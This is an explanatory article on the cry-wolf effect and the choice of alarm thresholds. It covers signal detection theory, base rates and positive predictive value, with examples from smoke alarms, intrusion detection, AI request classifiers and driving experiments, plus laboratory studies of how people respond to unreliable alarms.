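# The Cry-Wolf Effect and the Choice of Alarm Thresholds

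## What an alarm threshold decides

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less often or more slowly to an alarm after it has given them false alarms. The number of false alarms depends partly on the threshold, the measured level at which the alarm sounds. A household smoke alarm, for example, sounds when the amount of smoke it measures reaches the threshold, whether the smoke comes from a burning sofa or a pan of bacon. A manufacturer who lowers the threshold gives the household earlier warning of a fire but also more false alarms from cooking.

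Early warning matters more now that houses contain more foam padding and other flammable material. *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)*, an account of smoke-alarm research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that people had about three minutes to escape a flaming fire in tests in 2004, compared with 17 minutes in the tests of the 1970s. But an alarm that detects smaller fires also tends to go off more often during cooking, and frustrated householders then disable or ignore it. A threshold low enough to catch every fire may therefore leave some homes with an alarm that nobody responds to.

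### The four outcomes

On any occasion a hazard is either present or absent, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | Hit | Miss |
| **Hazard absent** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The detection rate is the share of real hazards that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set it off. These two rates determine the other two percentages in the table, because each row adds up to 100%. A detector that catches 90% of hazards misses the other 10%, and the share of harmless events that don't set off the alarm can be worked out the same way from the bottom row.

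An alarm's detection rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately. A smoke alarm that rings constantly has a detection rate of 100%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example for human memory. A person looks at 25 faces and later says "yes" when asked whether each one is familiar. That person may have an excellent memory or none at all, and only a test that includes new faces can show which.

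### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard account of how the two rates are connected. It assumes that a detector gives every event a score, and that scores vary even among events of the same kind. One sofa fire sends thick smoke straight to the alarm, while another smoulders behind a closed door, and the smoke from frying bacon varies too. A graph of how often each score occurs has one hump for harmless events and another, further to the right, for hazards. Where the humps overlap, a score could have come from either kind of event.

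The threshold is a vertical line through this picture, and everything to the right of it sets off the alarm. The share of the hazard hump to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the share of the harmless hump to the right is the false-alarm rate.

In the simplest version of the theory, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is then enough to describe how well the detector distinguishes hazards from harmless events. This distance is written d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and is generally called discriminability.

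Suppose that scores are normally distributed and d′ is 3, with harmless events averaging a score of 0 and hazards a score of 3. A threshold of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations below the hazards' average, so the detector catches 93.3% of hazards. It is also one and a half standard deviations above the harmless average, so 6.7% of harmless events set off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 3 puts it at the hazards' average, so the detector misses half of the hazards, while the share of harmless events that set off the alarm falls to 0.13%.

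| Threshold (d′ = 3) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 99.87% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 0.13% |

Each row describes the same detector. Going down the table, false alarms fall and misses rise. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 catches about four more hazards per hundred and adds about nine false alarms per hundred harmless events. Lowering it again, from 1.0 to 0, catches only two more hazards per hundred and adds 34 false alarms per hundred harmless events. Catching the last few hazards adds by far the most false alarms, which is why a policy of missing nothing produces so many.

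The calculation also runs backwards. An analyst who knows only the two rates can recover d′ with the formula

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For 93.3% and 6.7% this gives 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. For 50% and 0.13% it gives 0 − (−3) = 3, as it should.

A buyer who compares two alarms by percentage correct could mistake a difference in settings for a difference in quality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from face recognition, in which one person recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones, while another's figures are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they tell old faces from new about equally well and differ only in how readily they say yes. But averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time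 and the second 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory.

### The ROC curve, and what a better detector changes

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from very high to very low. It starts at the bottom left, where the alarm never sounds, and ends at the top right, where it always does. A detector with no discriminability gives a straight diagonal because its alarm sounds at the same rate for hazards and harmless events. The better the detector, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where a detector would catch every hazard and raise no false alarms.

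Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, and the best choice depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common hazards are. An engineer who wants to reduce both errors at once needs a different curve. With d′ at 4 and the threshold again halfway between the averages, the detection rate rises to 97.7% and the false-alarm rate drops to 2.3%, so both errors shrink by about two thirds.

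Weaker detectors leave much less room to reduce false alarms without missing hazards. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave volunteers a simulated chemical plant whose alarm had a d′ of 1.09, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Under the equal-variance model, raising the threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 6.7% would reduce the detection rate to about a third.

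Real scores often depart from the model. If the two distributions differ in width, a single d′ no longer describes the whole ROC curve, and analysts often prefer to use the area under the curve. That area is 0.5 for a useless detector, 1 for a perfect one, and about 0.98 when d′ is 3. Departures from the model matter most at high thresholds. The 0.13% in the table depends on the far tail of the harmless distribution, so slightly more unusually smoky breakfasts than the model predicts would make it several times larger.

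Smoke alarms show how hard it can be to build a better detector. The panel responsible for the US standard wanted earlier detection without more cooking alarms, so it required new models to sound for both flaming and smouldering polyurethane foam and to pass a cooking test. ULSE's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217* describes the cooking test, in which two frozen hamburger patties broil in an electric range ten feet from the alarm. The alarm must not sound before the smoke dims light by a certain amount. When NIST ran the new tests on a group of older alarms in 2016, none passed all of them.

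Models that do pass have since gone on sale. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024) compared four of them with six older models in a mock kitchen, using cooking tests that included frying bacon, burning toast and baking frozen pizza. As a group, the new alarms were not clearly better at staying silent. However, they have to meet stricter fire tests, and if they do respond better to burning foam while sounding about as often for cooking, they lie on a better ROC curve. Households would then have fewer missed fires and about as many false alarms from cooking as before.

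### Rates, ratios and other confusing terms

Several measures have similar names and different denominators.

| Term | Definition | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Hits ÷ all hazards | Hit rate, true-positive rate, recall, sensitivity |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all harmless events | False-positive rate |
| False-alarm ratio | False alarms ÷ all alarms | One minus the positive predictive value |
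| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Hits ÷ all alarms | Alarm reliability |
| Base rate | Hazards ÷ all monitored events | Prevalence |

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio cause the most trouble, partly because meteorologists abbreviate both as FAR. The weather-forecasting paper *False alarms and close calls* gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003. This figure was actually the ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. A rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters issued warnings on about three quarters of the occasions when no tornado came. A correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), acknowledged the error and reported that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007 had used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The ratio also has variants. The Japan Meteorological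 Agency divides false alarms by all forecast events, but notes that the denominator is sometimes the total number of events.

The difference between the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio matters for the cry-wolf effect. The threshold and d′ fix the rate, but people who hear the alarms experience the ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false. The ratio also depends on the base rate, so it can be very high even when the false-alarm rate is low.

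"Nuisance alarm" has an even looser meaning. NIST uses it for a smoke alarm that sounds for something other than a fire. exida's *Nuisance Alarms* (2017), a training session from a process-safety consultancy, applies it to industrial alarms that sound excessively or unnecessarily, or that persist after the operator has taken the correct action. The short reference entry *Nuisance alarms* limits it to repeated warnings about an actual hazard that the operators already know about.

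Suppose a pump has failed, the operator has sent a mechanic, and the alarm keeps sounding. Each repetition counts as a hit, not a false alarm, because the hazard is real. It is still a nuisance alarm, because it is correct by the detector's rule but gives nobody anything new to do. Raising the threshold would not solve this, since a threshold high enough to silence the repetitions would also have silenced the first warning. A higher d′ would not help either. *Nuisance alarms* proposes turning the alarm into an unobtrusive reminder once the operator has acknowledged it.

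When bacon smoke sets off a smoke alarm, the alarm is correct but a nuisance if it is meant to detect smoke, and false if it is meant to detect fire. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a count of false alarms means little until the person counting has defined the hazard.

"Conservative" can mean opposite things in different fields, so "high" and "low" are clearer descriptions of a threshold. In signal detection theory, a conservative observer says yes only when sure, which means a high threshold, few false alarms and more misses. The opposite setting is called "liberal". When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had tuned the model's safeguards "conservatively" and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that score requests for signs of misuse. Here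 "conservatively" meant a low threshold, which guards against misses rather than false alarms.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block, accepting extra false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests. A wider margin means a lower threshold.

A detector can block fewer requests without getting better at detection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier cut the number of times a biology question went to a less capable model by about 85%. A higher threshold alone could have caused that drop. Showing that the classifier itself improved requires detection rates from before and after the retraining. On detection, Anthropic offered a general assurance that the new classifier still triggers for harmful and dual-use research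 content.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea of treating perception as a noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly heavier or lighter from one lift to the next because of random variation in the nervous system. The errors people make in comparing two weights can then be used to measure how far apart the sensations are. Applying this idea to alarms owes much to radar, whose operators had to pick out signals amid random noise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, Swets borrowed signal detection theory from radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decisions. He and Wilson Tanner published a version for yes-or-no judgements in 1954, and in 1966 he and David Green wrote the standard book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Diagnostic medicine took up ROC analysis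 in the 1970s and 1980s, and machine learning now uses it routinely.

None of this covers how repeated false alarms affect the listener. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz addressed that question in Breznitz (1984), *Cry Wolf*, a book of experiments and theory whose title alludes to the fable of the shepherd boy. Some papers, including Wiczorek and Manzey's, date the book to 1983, but the publisher and library catalogues give 1984. Its chapter titles refer to the "False Alarm Effect", and the current name, the "cry-wolf effect", came from the book's title. Bliss (1993), *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, brought the idea into research on alarm responses. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, then investigated whether the effect existed for alarms and how badly it affected the people who had to respond to them.

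## Why most alarms for rare hazards are false

A detector that seldom errs can still give mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare enough. Harmless events then outnumber hazards so heavily that even the small share that trigger an alarm outnumber all the hazards.

### Counting the alarms

If one event in 10,000 is a hazard, a million events include 100 hazards. A detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 99 of them, but it also sounds for 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes 9,999 false alarms.

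| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **Hazard absent** | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the same figures in a medical example. A patient tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, but the patient's chance of being ill is only about 1%. Axelsson admits that the answer surprised him too. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the disease is when judging the test result.

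Silence is far more trustworthy than an alarm. A hazard is present in only one of the 989,902 silences in the table. The share of silences that are correct is the negative predictive value. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that this value tends to rise as the base rate falls, while the PPV drops.

### The formula, and the false-alarm rate it requires

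Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers the general case:

PPV = (b × D) ÷ (b × D + (1 − b) × F),

where b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The top line is the share of all events that are hits, and the bottom line is the share of all events that set off the alarm.

The rule is simpler in odds. A base rate of one in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999 that any given event is a hazard. An alarm multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

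odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (D ÷ F).

Here D ÷ F is 99, so the odds become 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The alarm is strong evidence, since it makes a hazard about 98 times as likely as before. But the hazard was so unlikely to begin with that the alarm is still probably false.

The odds also show exactly when false alarms are in the majority: whenever D ÷ F is smaller than the odds against a hazard. For half of the alarms to be true at a base rate of one in 10,000, the detection rate must be 9,999 times the false-alarm rate. Rearranging the formula gives the false-alarm rate that any chosen PPV requires:

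F = D × b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

At a detection rate of 99%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its current rate, for half of its alarms to be true. For 90% of them to be true, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%.

| Base rate | PPV (D = 99%, F = 1%) | False-alarm rate needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 11% |
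| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Catching more hazards barely raises the detector's PPV. If it caught all 100 hazards in the million events instead of 99, its PPV would rise from 0.98% to 0.99%.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of alarms true, but the detector then misses more hazards. A detector with these two rates has a d′ of about 4.65, far better than the examples in the previous section. Under the equal-variance model, a threshold high enough to make half of its alarms true would miss about 19 hazards in every 100 instead of one. That estimate is rough because it relies on the far tail of the harmless distribution. For weaker detectors, even a very high threshold may not be enough. With a d′ of 3, the threshold that misses half of all hazards still gives a PPV of less than 4% at this base rate.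 Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that warnings of rare dangers often have a low PPV even when the detector is very sensitive and the threshold very strict.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007) observe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers usually set a low alarm threshold because they assume misses are worse than false alarms. This may be sound, but only if the designer has worked out how many false alarms the threshold will produce. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), reviewing how people use automation, concluded that designers often fail to consider the hazard's base rate when they trade false alarms against misses.

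### Collision warnings and computer intrusions

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. They argued that only a small proportion of warnings would come before a real collision, because collisions are so rare. They expected this even though radars had become cheap and reliable, sensors had little noise, and accurate algorithms existed for particular types of crash, such as rear-end collisions.

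As an invented example, suppose that a car's warning system assesses ten braking vehicles an hour, that the driver spends 500 hours a year on the road, and that one in 10,000 of these encounters would end in a crash without a warning. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 50 false warnings a year, or roughly one a week, and one true warning about every two years.

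Axelsson considered software that watches a computer network for intruders. In his example, a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records into tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is one in 50,000.

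| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | PPV if D = 100% | PPV if D = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness is limited far more by how often it flags harmless events than by how well it recognises intrusions. He wanted a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 and compared that target with published test results. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour gave at least ten times too many false alarms. Some that looked for traces of known attacks came close.

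More recent figures from a real network show the same imbalance as these older results and Axelsson's hypothetical site. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, reports that the monitoring system at the University of North Carolina Wilmington raised about 100 alarms a day, while only two to four security incidents occurred. Even if the system caught every incident and raised one alarm for each, at most about 4% of its alarms were true. The system also flagged some 10,000 "notable behaviors" a day.

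### Where the argument can fail

The argument has three premises, each of which can be false: the hazard is rare, the scores of hazards and harmless events overlap, and the detector checks every event.

How rare a hazard must be for most alarms to be false depends on the detector. In their simulated chemical plant, Wiczorek and Manzey kept a weak alarm's detection and false-alarm rates fixed and varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 80%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, rose from about 10% to about 90%, so even this alarm was usually right where faults were common. But its silence became less trustworthy. In experiments with the same range of PPVs, Manzey and colleagues report that the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, fell from 98% to 41%. They also say that PPVs below 50% are much more common in the field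 than higher ones, so hazards are usually rare enough for most alarms to be false.

If no harmless event ever scored above the threshold, every alarm would be true, however rare the hazard. Software that looks for the exact traces of a known attack can come close to this, partly because it defines the hazard narrowly. Axelsson notes that a more general description of an attack catches more variations of it but also raises more false alarms. In tests that Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US military research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. When a hazard is rare, most alarms can be false even if few harmless events score above the threshold. At a base rate of one in 10,000, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% still leaves about ten false alarms for every true one.

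Designers can most easily reduce the share of false alarms by having the detector watch only cases where the hazard is more likely. In Axelsson's medical example, a doctor who tests only patients with suspicious symptoms might find that one in ten has the disease. With the same test, 92% of positive results would then be correct, compared with 1% if the doctor tests everyone.

Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, describe a related idea for cars, in which a system that monitors the driver could delay or suppress collision alerts when the driver is watching the road and give them earlier when the driver is distracted. They cite an official estimate that distraction and inattention account for about a quarter of crashes. If drivers were distracted 5% of the time, their crash risk during that time would be five times the average, and a base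 rate of one in 10,000 would become one in 2,000. The PPV of the 99% detector would then rise from about 1% to nearly 5%.

That is a useful gain, but a detector that was active only during distraction would miss the other three quarters of crashes. Smith and Zhang's proposed system therefore stays on and adjusts only the timing of its warnings. The calculation also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 1% in the riskier group, but it may be higher because harmless events in that group can look more like hazards. For example, patients who have symptoms but not the disease often have another illness, and may be more likely than healthy people to test positive.

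### What counts as one event

Medical tests can be counted by patient, but many detectors monitor continuously. A smoke alarm that took a reading every minute would take 525,600 readings a year. If one harmless reading in 10,000 set it off, the household would hear about 53 false alarms a year.

Counting alarms over time avoids the need to choose a unit:

PPV = true alarms per day ÷ (true alarms per day + false alarms per day).

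If Axelsson's network produces two true alarms and one false alarm a day, the PPV is 67%. With 100 false alarms a day instead of one, it falls to 2%. PPV can be calculated from these counts alone, without deciding how many harmless events took place.

The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one event. One false alarm a day is a rate of one in 100,000 if an event is a group of ten audit records, and one in a million if each record counts separately. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure for the same product. The formula for PPV works with both, as long as the base rate uses the same unit. Axelsson acknowledges that his groups of ten were a simplification and that different detectors and kinds of intrusion may need different units.

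*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes the base rate to be the proportion of hackers among a system's users, and warns that a user flagged by even a good detector may be no more likely to be a hacker than to be a normal user. The false-alarm rate can be much higher per user than per event. If the rate is 0.1% per event, an ordinary user generates 1,000 events a month, and errors are independent, then a rule that puts a user under suspicion after a single alarm would wrongly flag about 63% of ordinary users each month.

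### When the base rate is unknown or changes

Axelsson had to assume his base rate because figures for real intrusions were hard to find, and he called his probabilities subjective. With a perfect detection rate and one false alarm a day, the PPV would be 67% at his assumed rate of two intrusions a day, but only 17% at one intrusion every five days.

Operators who investigate every alarm can measure the PPV directly. The base rate is harder to learn, because missed hazards leave no alarm to investigate. It is also hard to estimate from the number of alarms. In the example of a million events, doubling the number of hazards from 100 to 200 would increase total alarms by only 1%, from 10,098 to 10,196. The PPV would almost double, but an operator who only counted alarms would probably not notice.

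Successfully preventing a hazard lowers the PPV of its alarm. If burglaries are already rare and better locks halve their number, the PPV of a burglar alarm also falls by almost half, even though the alarm works as well as before.

The base rate also depends on how the hazard is defined. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) give an example from air traffic control in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*. They define a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. A controller with many climbing and descending aircraft may want to act when two are still 8 miles apart, yet be untroubled by 6 miles in level cruise. Counting the 8-mile case as a hazard gives a higher base rate than applying the formal limit.

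### Why balanced tests flatter a detector

Hazards that are rare in use are also rare in a random sample. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about a million events to find 100 hazards. Testers therefore often collect hazards deliberately and mix them with a similar number of harmless cases.

In a test with 1,000 hazardous cases and 1,000 safe ones, the 99% detector would give 990 true alarms and 10 false ones. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, would be 99%, compared with about 1% in use. The detection rate and false-alarm rate from the test can still be accurate, because each is calculated from only one kind of case. The PPV doesn't carry over, because it depends partly on the mix of cases the tester chose.

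The correction divides the odds that an alarm is true in the test by the odds of a hazard in the test set, then multiplies by the odds of a hazard in use. Here the odds of a true alarm in the test are 99 to 1, and the odds of a hazard are 1 to 1 in the test set and 1 to 9,999 in use. The odds that an alarm in use is true are again 1 to 101.

Experiments with people often use a high base rate so that participants meet enough hazards in an hour or two for the experimenters to measure their responses. In one condition of Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, student pilots used a cockpit display that showed 46 aircraft on conflicting paths and 34 others. The alert sounded for 36 of the conflicts and 10 of the other aircraft, so 78% of its alarms were true. If only one aircraft in 100 had been on a conflicting path, the same alert would have had a PPV of less than 3%.

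In the simulator study *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007), drivers received a warning about every 30 to 45 seconds. Even in the condition with unreliable alarms, one warning in four was true. Such studies can compare alarm designs, but their participants meet hazards far more often than ordinary drivers do.

Percentage correct is just as misleading. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.99% of the time and scores higher than the 99% detector. On a test set with equal numbers of hazards and non-hazards, the same alarm would be right half of the time, no better than chance.

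A small test also cannot measure a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases. By a standard statistical rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, with a detection rate of 99% and a base rate of one in 10,000, the PPV would be about 3%. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

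A larger test will not help if its harmless cases differ from those the detector will encounter in use. The DARPA tests used simulated network traffic modelled on that of a US Air Force base and a research institute. Axelsson noticed that false alarms did not increase when the testers introduced new attacks, and he suspected that this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same. A detector could have learned that traffic too closely and would then raise more false alarms when ordinary users did something new. He could not check this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data. Roden cites a similar criticism by John McHugh, who argued that testers must know how a false-alarm rate on artificial data relates to the rate on natural data. A tester who fills the set with unusually difficult harmless cases will instead overestimate how often the alarm sounds on an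 ordinary day.

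## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

In most laboratory experiments, people respond to alarms less often, or more slowly, as the share of alarms that are true (the PPV) falls. The size of this effect depends heavily on what else they have to do and what they lose by responding.

### How often people respond

In early experiments described in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Breznitz warned people of a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. Breznitz found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible.

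In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton set off alarms while 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task that combined thinking with hand control. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, each pairing a green, yellow or red light with a warning sound from a civilian aircraft cockpit. The researchers measured the students' behavior rather than their beliefs, recording how often, how quickly and how accurately they responded.

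About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so, called all-or-none responders, answered practically every alarm or practically none. A student who matched exactly would answer 75 of 100 alarms when three quarters were true, and 25 when a quarter were. In the second case, if the student could not tell true alarms from false ones, a detector that caught 99% of hazards would lead to a response to only about 25% of them.

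Manzey and colleagues note that the students tended to answer somewhat more alarms than exact matching would predict. The split between matchers and all-or-none responders varies with the task. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's 2003 review of his own experiments, in which at most 12% of participants were all-or-none responders when they could check whether an alarm was true, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't.

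Wiczorek and Manzey later tested a wider range of PPVs in their simulated chemical plant. They divided 56 people into five groups, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with feedback on each wrong decision, and then handled the alarms while doing mental arithmetic. They could not check whether an alarm was true. The groups with PPVs of 70% and 90% responded to more than 90% of alarms. Response rates dropped sharply between 70% and 50%, and at the lower PPVs each group's average response rate was close to its PPV.

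Those averages were misleading, because a group can appear to match even if few of its members do. When Manzey and colleagues examined the same experiment person by person, they found that 16 of the 35 participants with a PPV of 50% or less had ignored more than 90% of their alarms, while another 16 had answered some and ignored others.

### How quickly people respond

Operators may respond to every alarm but do so too late. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had participants track a target and respond to occasional warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. Manzey and colleagues report that participants mostly responded quickly when the PPV (the share of warnings that were correct) was 39% or more, and slowly when it was 25%, the lowest value tested.

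At middling to low PPVs, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so an average would describe few of the actual responses. Participants seem to have either left the tracking task at once or put the warning off, rather than slowing a little with each drop in PPV, and delays became more common as more warnings were false.

Recent driving experiments show how soon false alarms can begin to slow people's responses. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 drivers in a simulator that warned them to make way for an emergency vehicle. Each driver received three alerts in about half an hour, one of them false. The false alert came first for half of the drivers and second for the rest. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the ambulance or police car.

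Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds. Those whose first alert was false delayed it by 8.45 seconds the first time a vehicle actually came. By the third alert, when every driver had experienced one true and one false alert, the two groups were about equal, at 3.6 and 3.95 seconds. This pattern would make sense if drivers were estimating the PPV from very little experience. After a single false alert, a driver has some reason to expect another, but one true and one false alert provide the same evidence in either order.

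The two groups are not perfectly comparable at the first true alert, because it was the first alert of the drive for one group and the second for the other. But *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, an earlier simulator experiment by Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, also found that drivers who had received a false alert were slower to move over than drivers who had received only true ones. It found no difference between drivers who had received one false alert and those who had received two.

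The effect can be much smaller when people have nothing else to attend to. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a preregistered online experiment with 2,000 UK residents. In each of ten seasons, participants had 500 points, saw a forecast with a stated probability of extreme weather, and said how much they would pay for protection against losing them all. One group had accurate forecasts, and about 75% of its warnings came true in the first nine seasons. Another group's forecasts often exaggerated the risk, and about 42% of its warnings came true.

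Both groups received accurate forecasts in the tenth season. Participants who had earlier received exaggerated forecasts offered an average of 305 points for protection after a warning, compared with 330 in the accurate group, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If participants had been risk-neutral and had valued protection only by how often past warnings had come true, the gap would have been about 160 points. They evidently gave more weight to the probability stated in the forecast than to the forecaster's record.

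### Workload

In *Behavioural Implications of Alarm Mistrust as a Function of Task Workload*, Bliss and Dunn (2000) examined whether unreliable alarms affect operators more when they are busy. According to Weibull and colleagues, participants performed a set of psychomotor tasks three times, each harder than the last, while responding to alarms that were sometimes false. Three groups received alarms at low, medium and high rates. Participants handled the alarms worse when the main task was harder and when alarms came more often. They also adjusted their response rate to the alarms' reliability, although some answered every alarm and one answered none.

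Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, measured the effect of workload at a fixed positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. Thirty students monitored two simulated engines while doing other tasks on a second screen. The detector was designed to catch 99% of problems with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but problems were so rare that only 18 of the 100 alarms in each half-hour session were true. The experimenters told the students this.

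The students responded to 51% of alarms when an autopilot did part of their work and to 40% when they had to steer by hand and deal with failing pumps. These figures are averages over two alarm designs with the same overall PPV. The students had no new reason to doubt the alarm during the busy periods, so the extra work must have reduced their responses in some way other than by increasing doubt.

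### Changing the response without changing the detector

Designers can also influence responses by changing the form of the alarm. In the dissertation behind the 1995 experiment, Bliss reported that the alarm's urgency had a "modest" but statistically significant effect on how often people responded, and on their speed and accuracy. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier research in which the effect of the PPV overshadowed any effect of urgency. In the simulator study by Weibull and colleagues, drivers who heard a spoken alert delayed the emergency vehicle by 3.37 seconds on average, compared with 5.41 seconds for drivers who saw the same message on the instrument panel. The researchers had designed the two versions to seem equally urgent and credible, so the difference may have arisen because the spoken one was easier to notice.

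Urgent sounds are most useful when designers reserve them for alarms that are more serious or more likely to be true. If every alarm sounds urgent, the sound doesn't help operators choose between them. Operators may respond faster for a while, but each false alarm is also more disruptive.

Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, investigated two ways of getting people to respond more often: making alarms more urgent, and telling people that false alarms were rarer than they really were. The second method targets people's belief about how often alarms are right, which seems to be the belief that matters most. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, participants' perceived PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) was a good predictor of how often they responded, with a correlation of 0.65.

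Outside a laboratory, the second method means deceiving the people who rely on the alarm. They would interrupt their work or leave their homes because of a figure that the organisation knew to be wrong. They could also easily discover the deception wherever they learn whether each alarm was true. Suppose an employer says that 75% of alarms are true when the real figure is 25%. About 63% of operators would find at most one true alarm among their first five. If the employer's figure were correct, fewer than 2% would. Operators who worked this out might doubt the employer's accurate statements too.

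Telling people honestly how reliable an alarm is can raise response rates. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants underestimated the PPV of the two most reliable alarms, so correcting them would have given them more reason to respond. People may also keep responding to an alarm they know is poor. Bustamante and Bliss's students knew that 82% of alarms were false and still responded to about half of all alarms.

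### Is it a mistake to ignore a mostly false alarm?

When true and false alarms look the same, matching produces fewer correct responses on average than always choosing the more likely option. The table shows the expected results for 100 alarms, 25 of them true.

| Policy | Hazards answered | Hazards ignored | Unnecessary responses | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
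| Match (answer 25% at random) | 6.25 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 62.5 |
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

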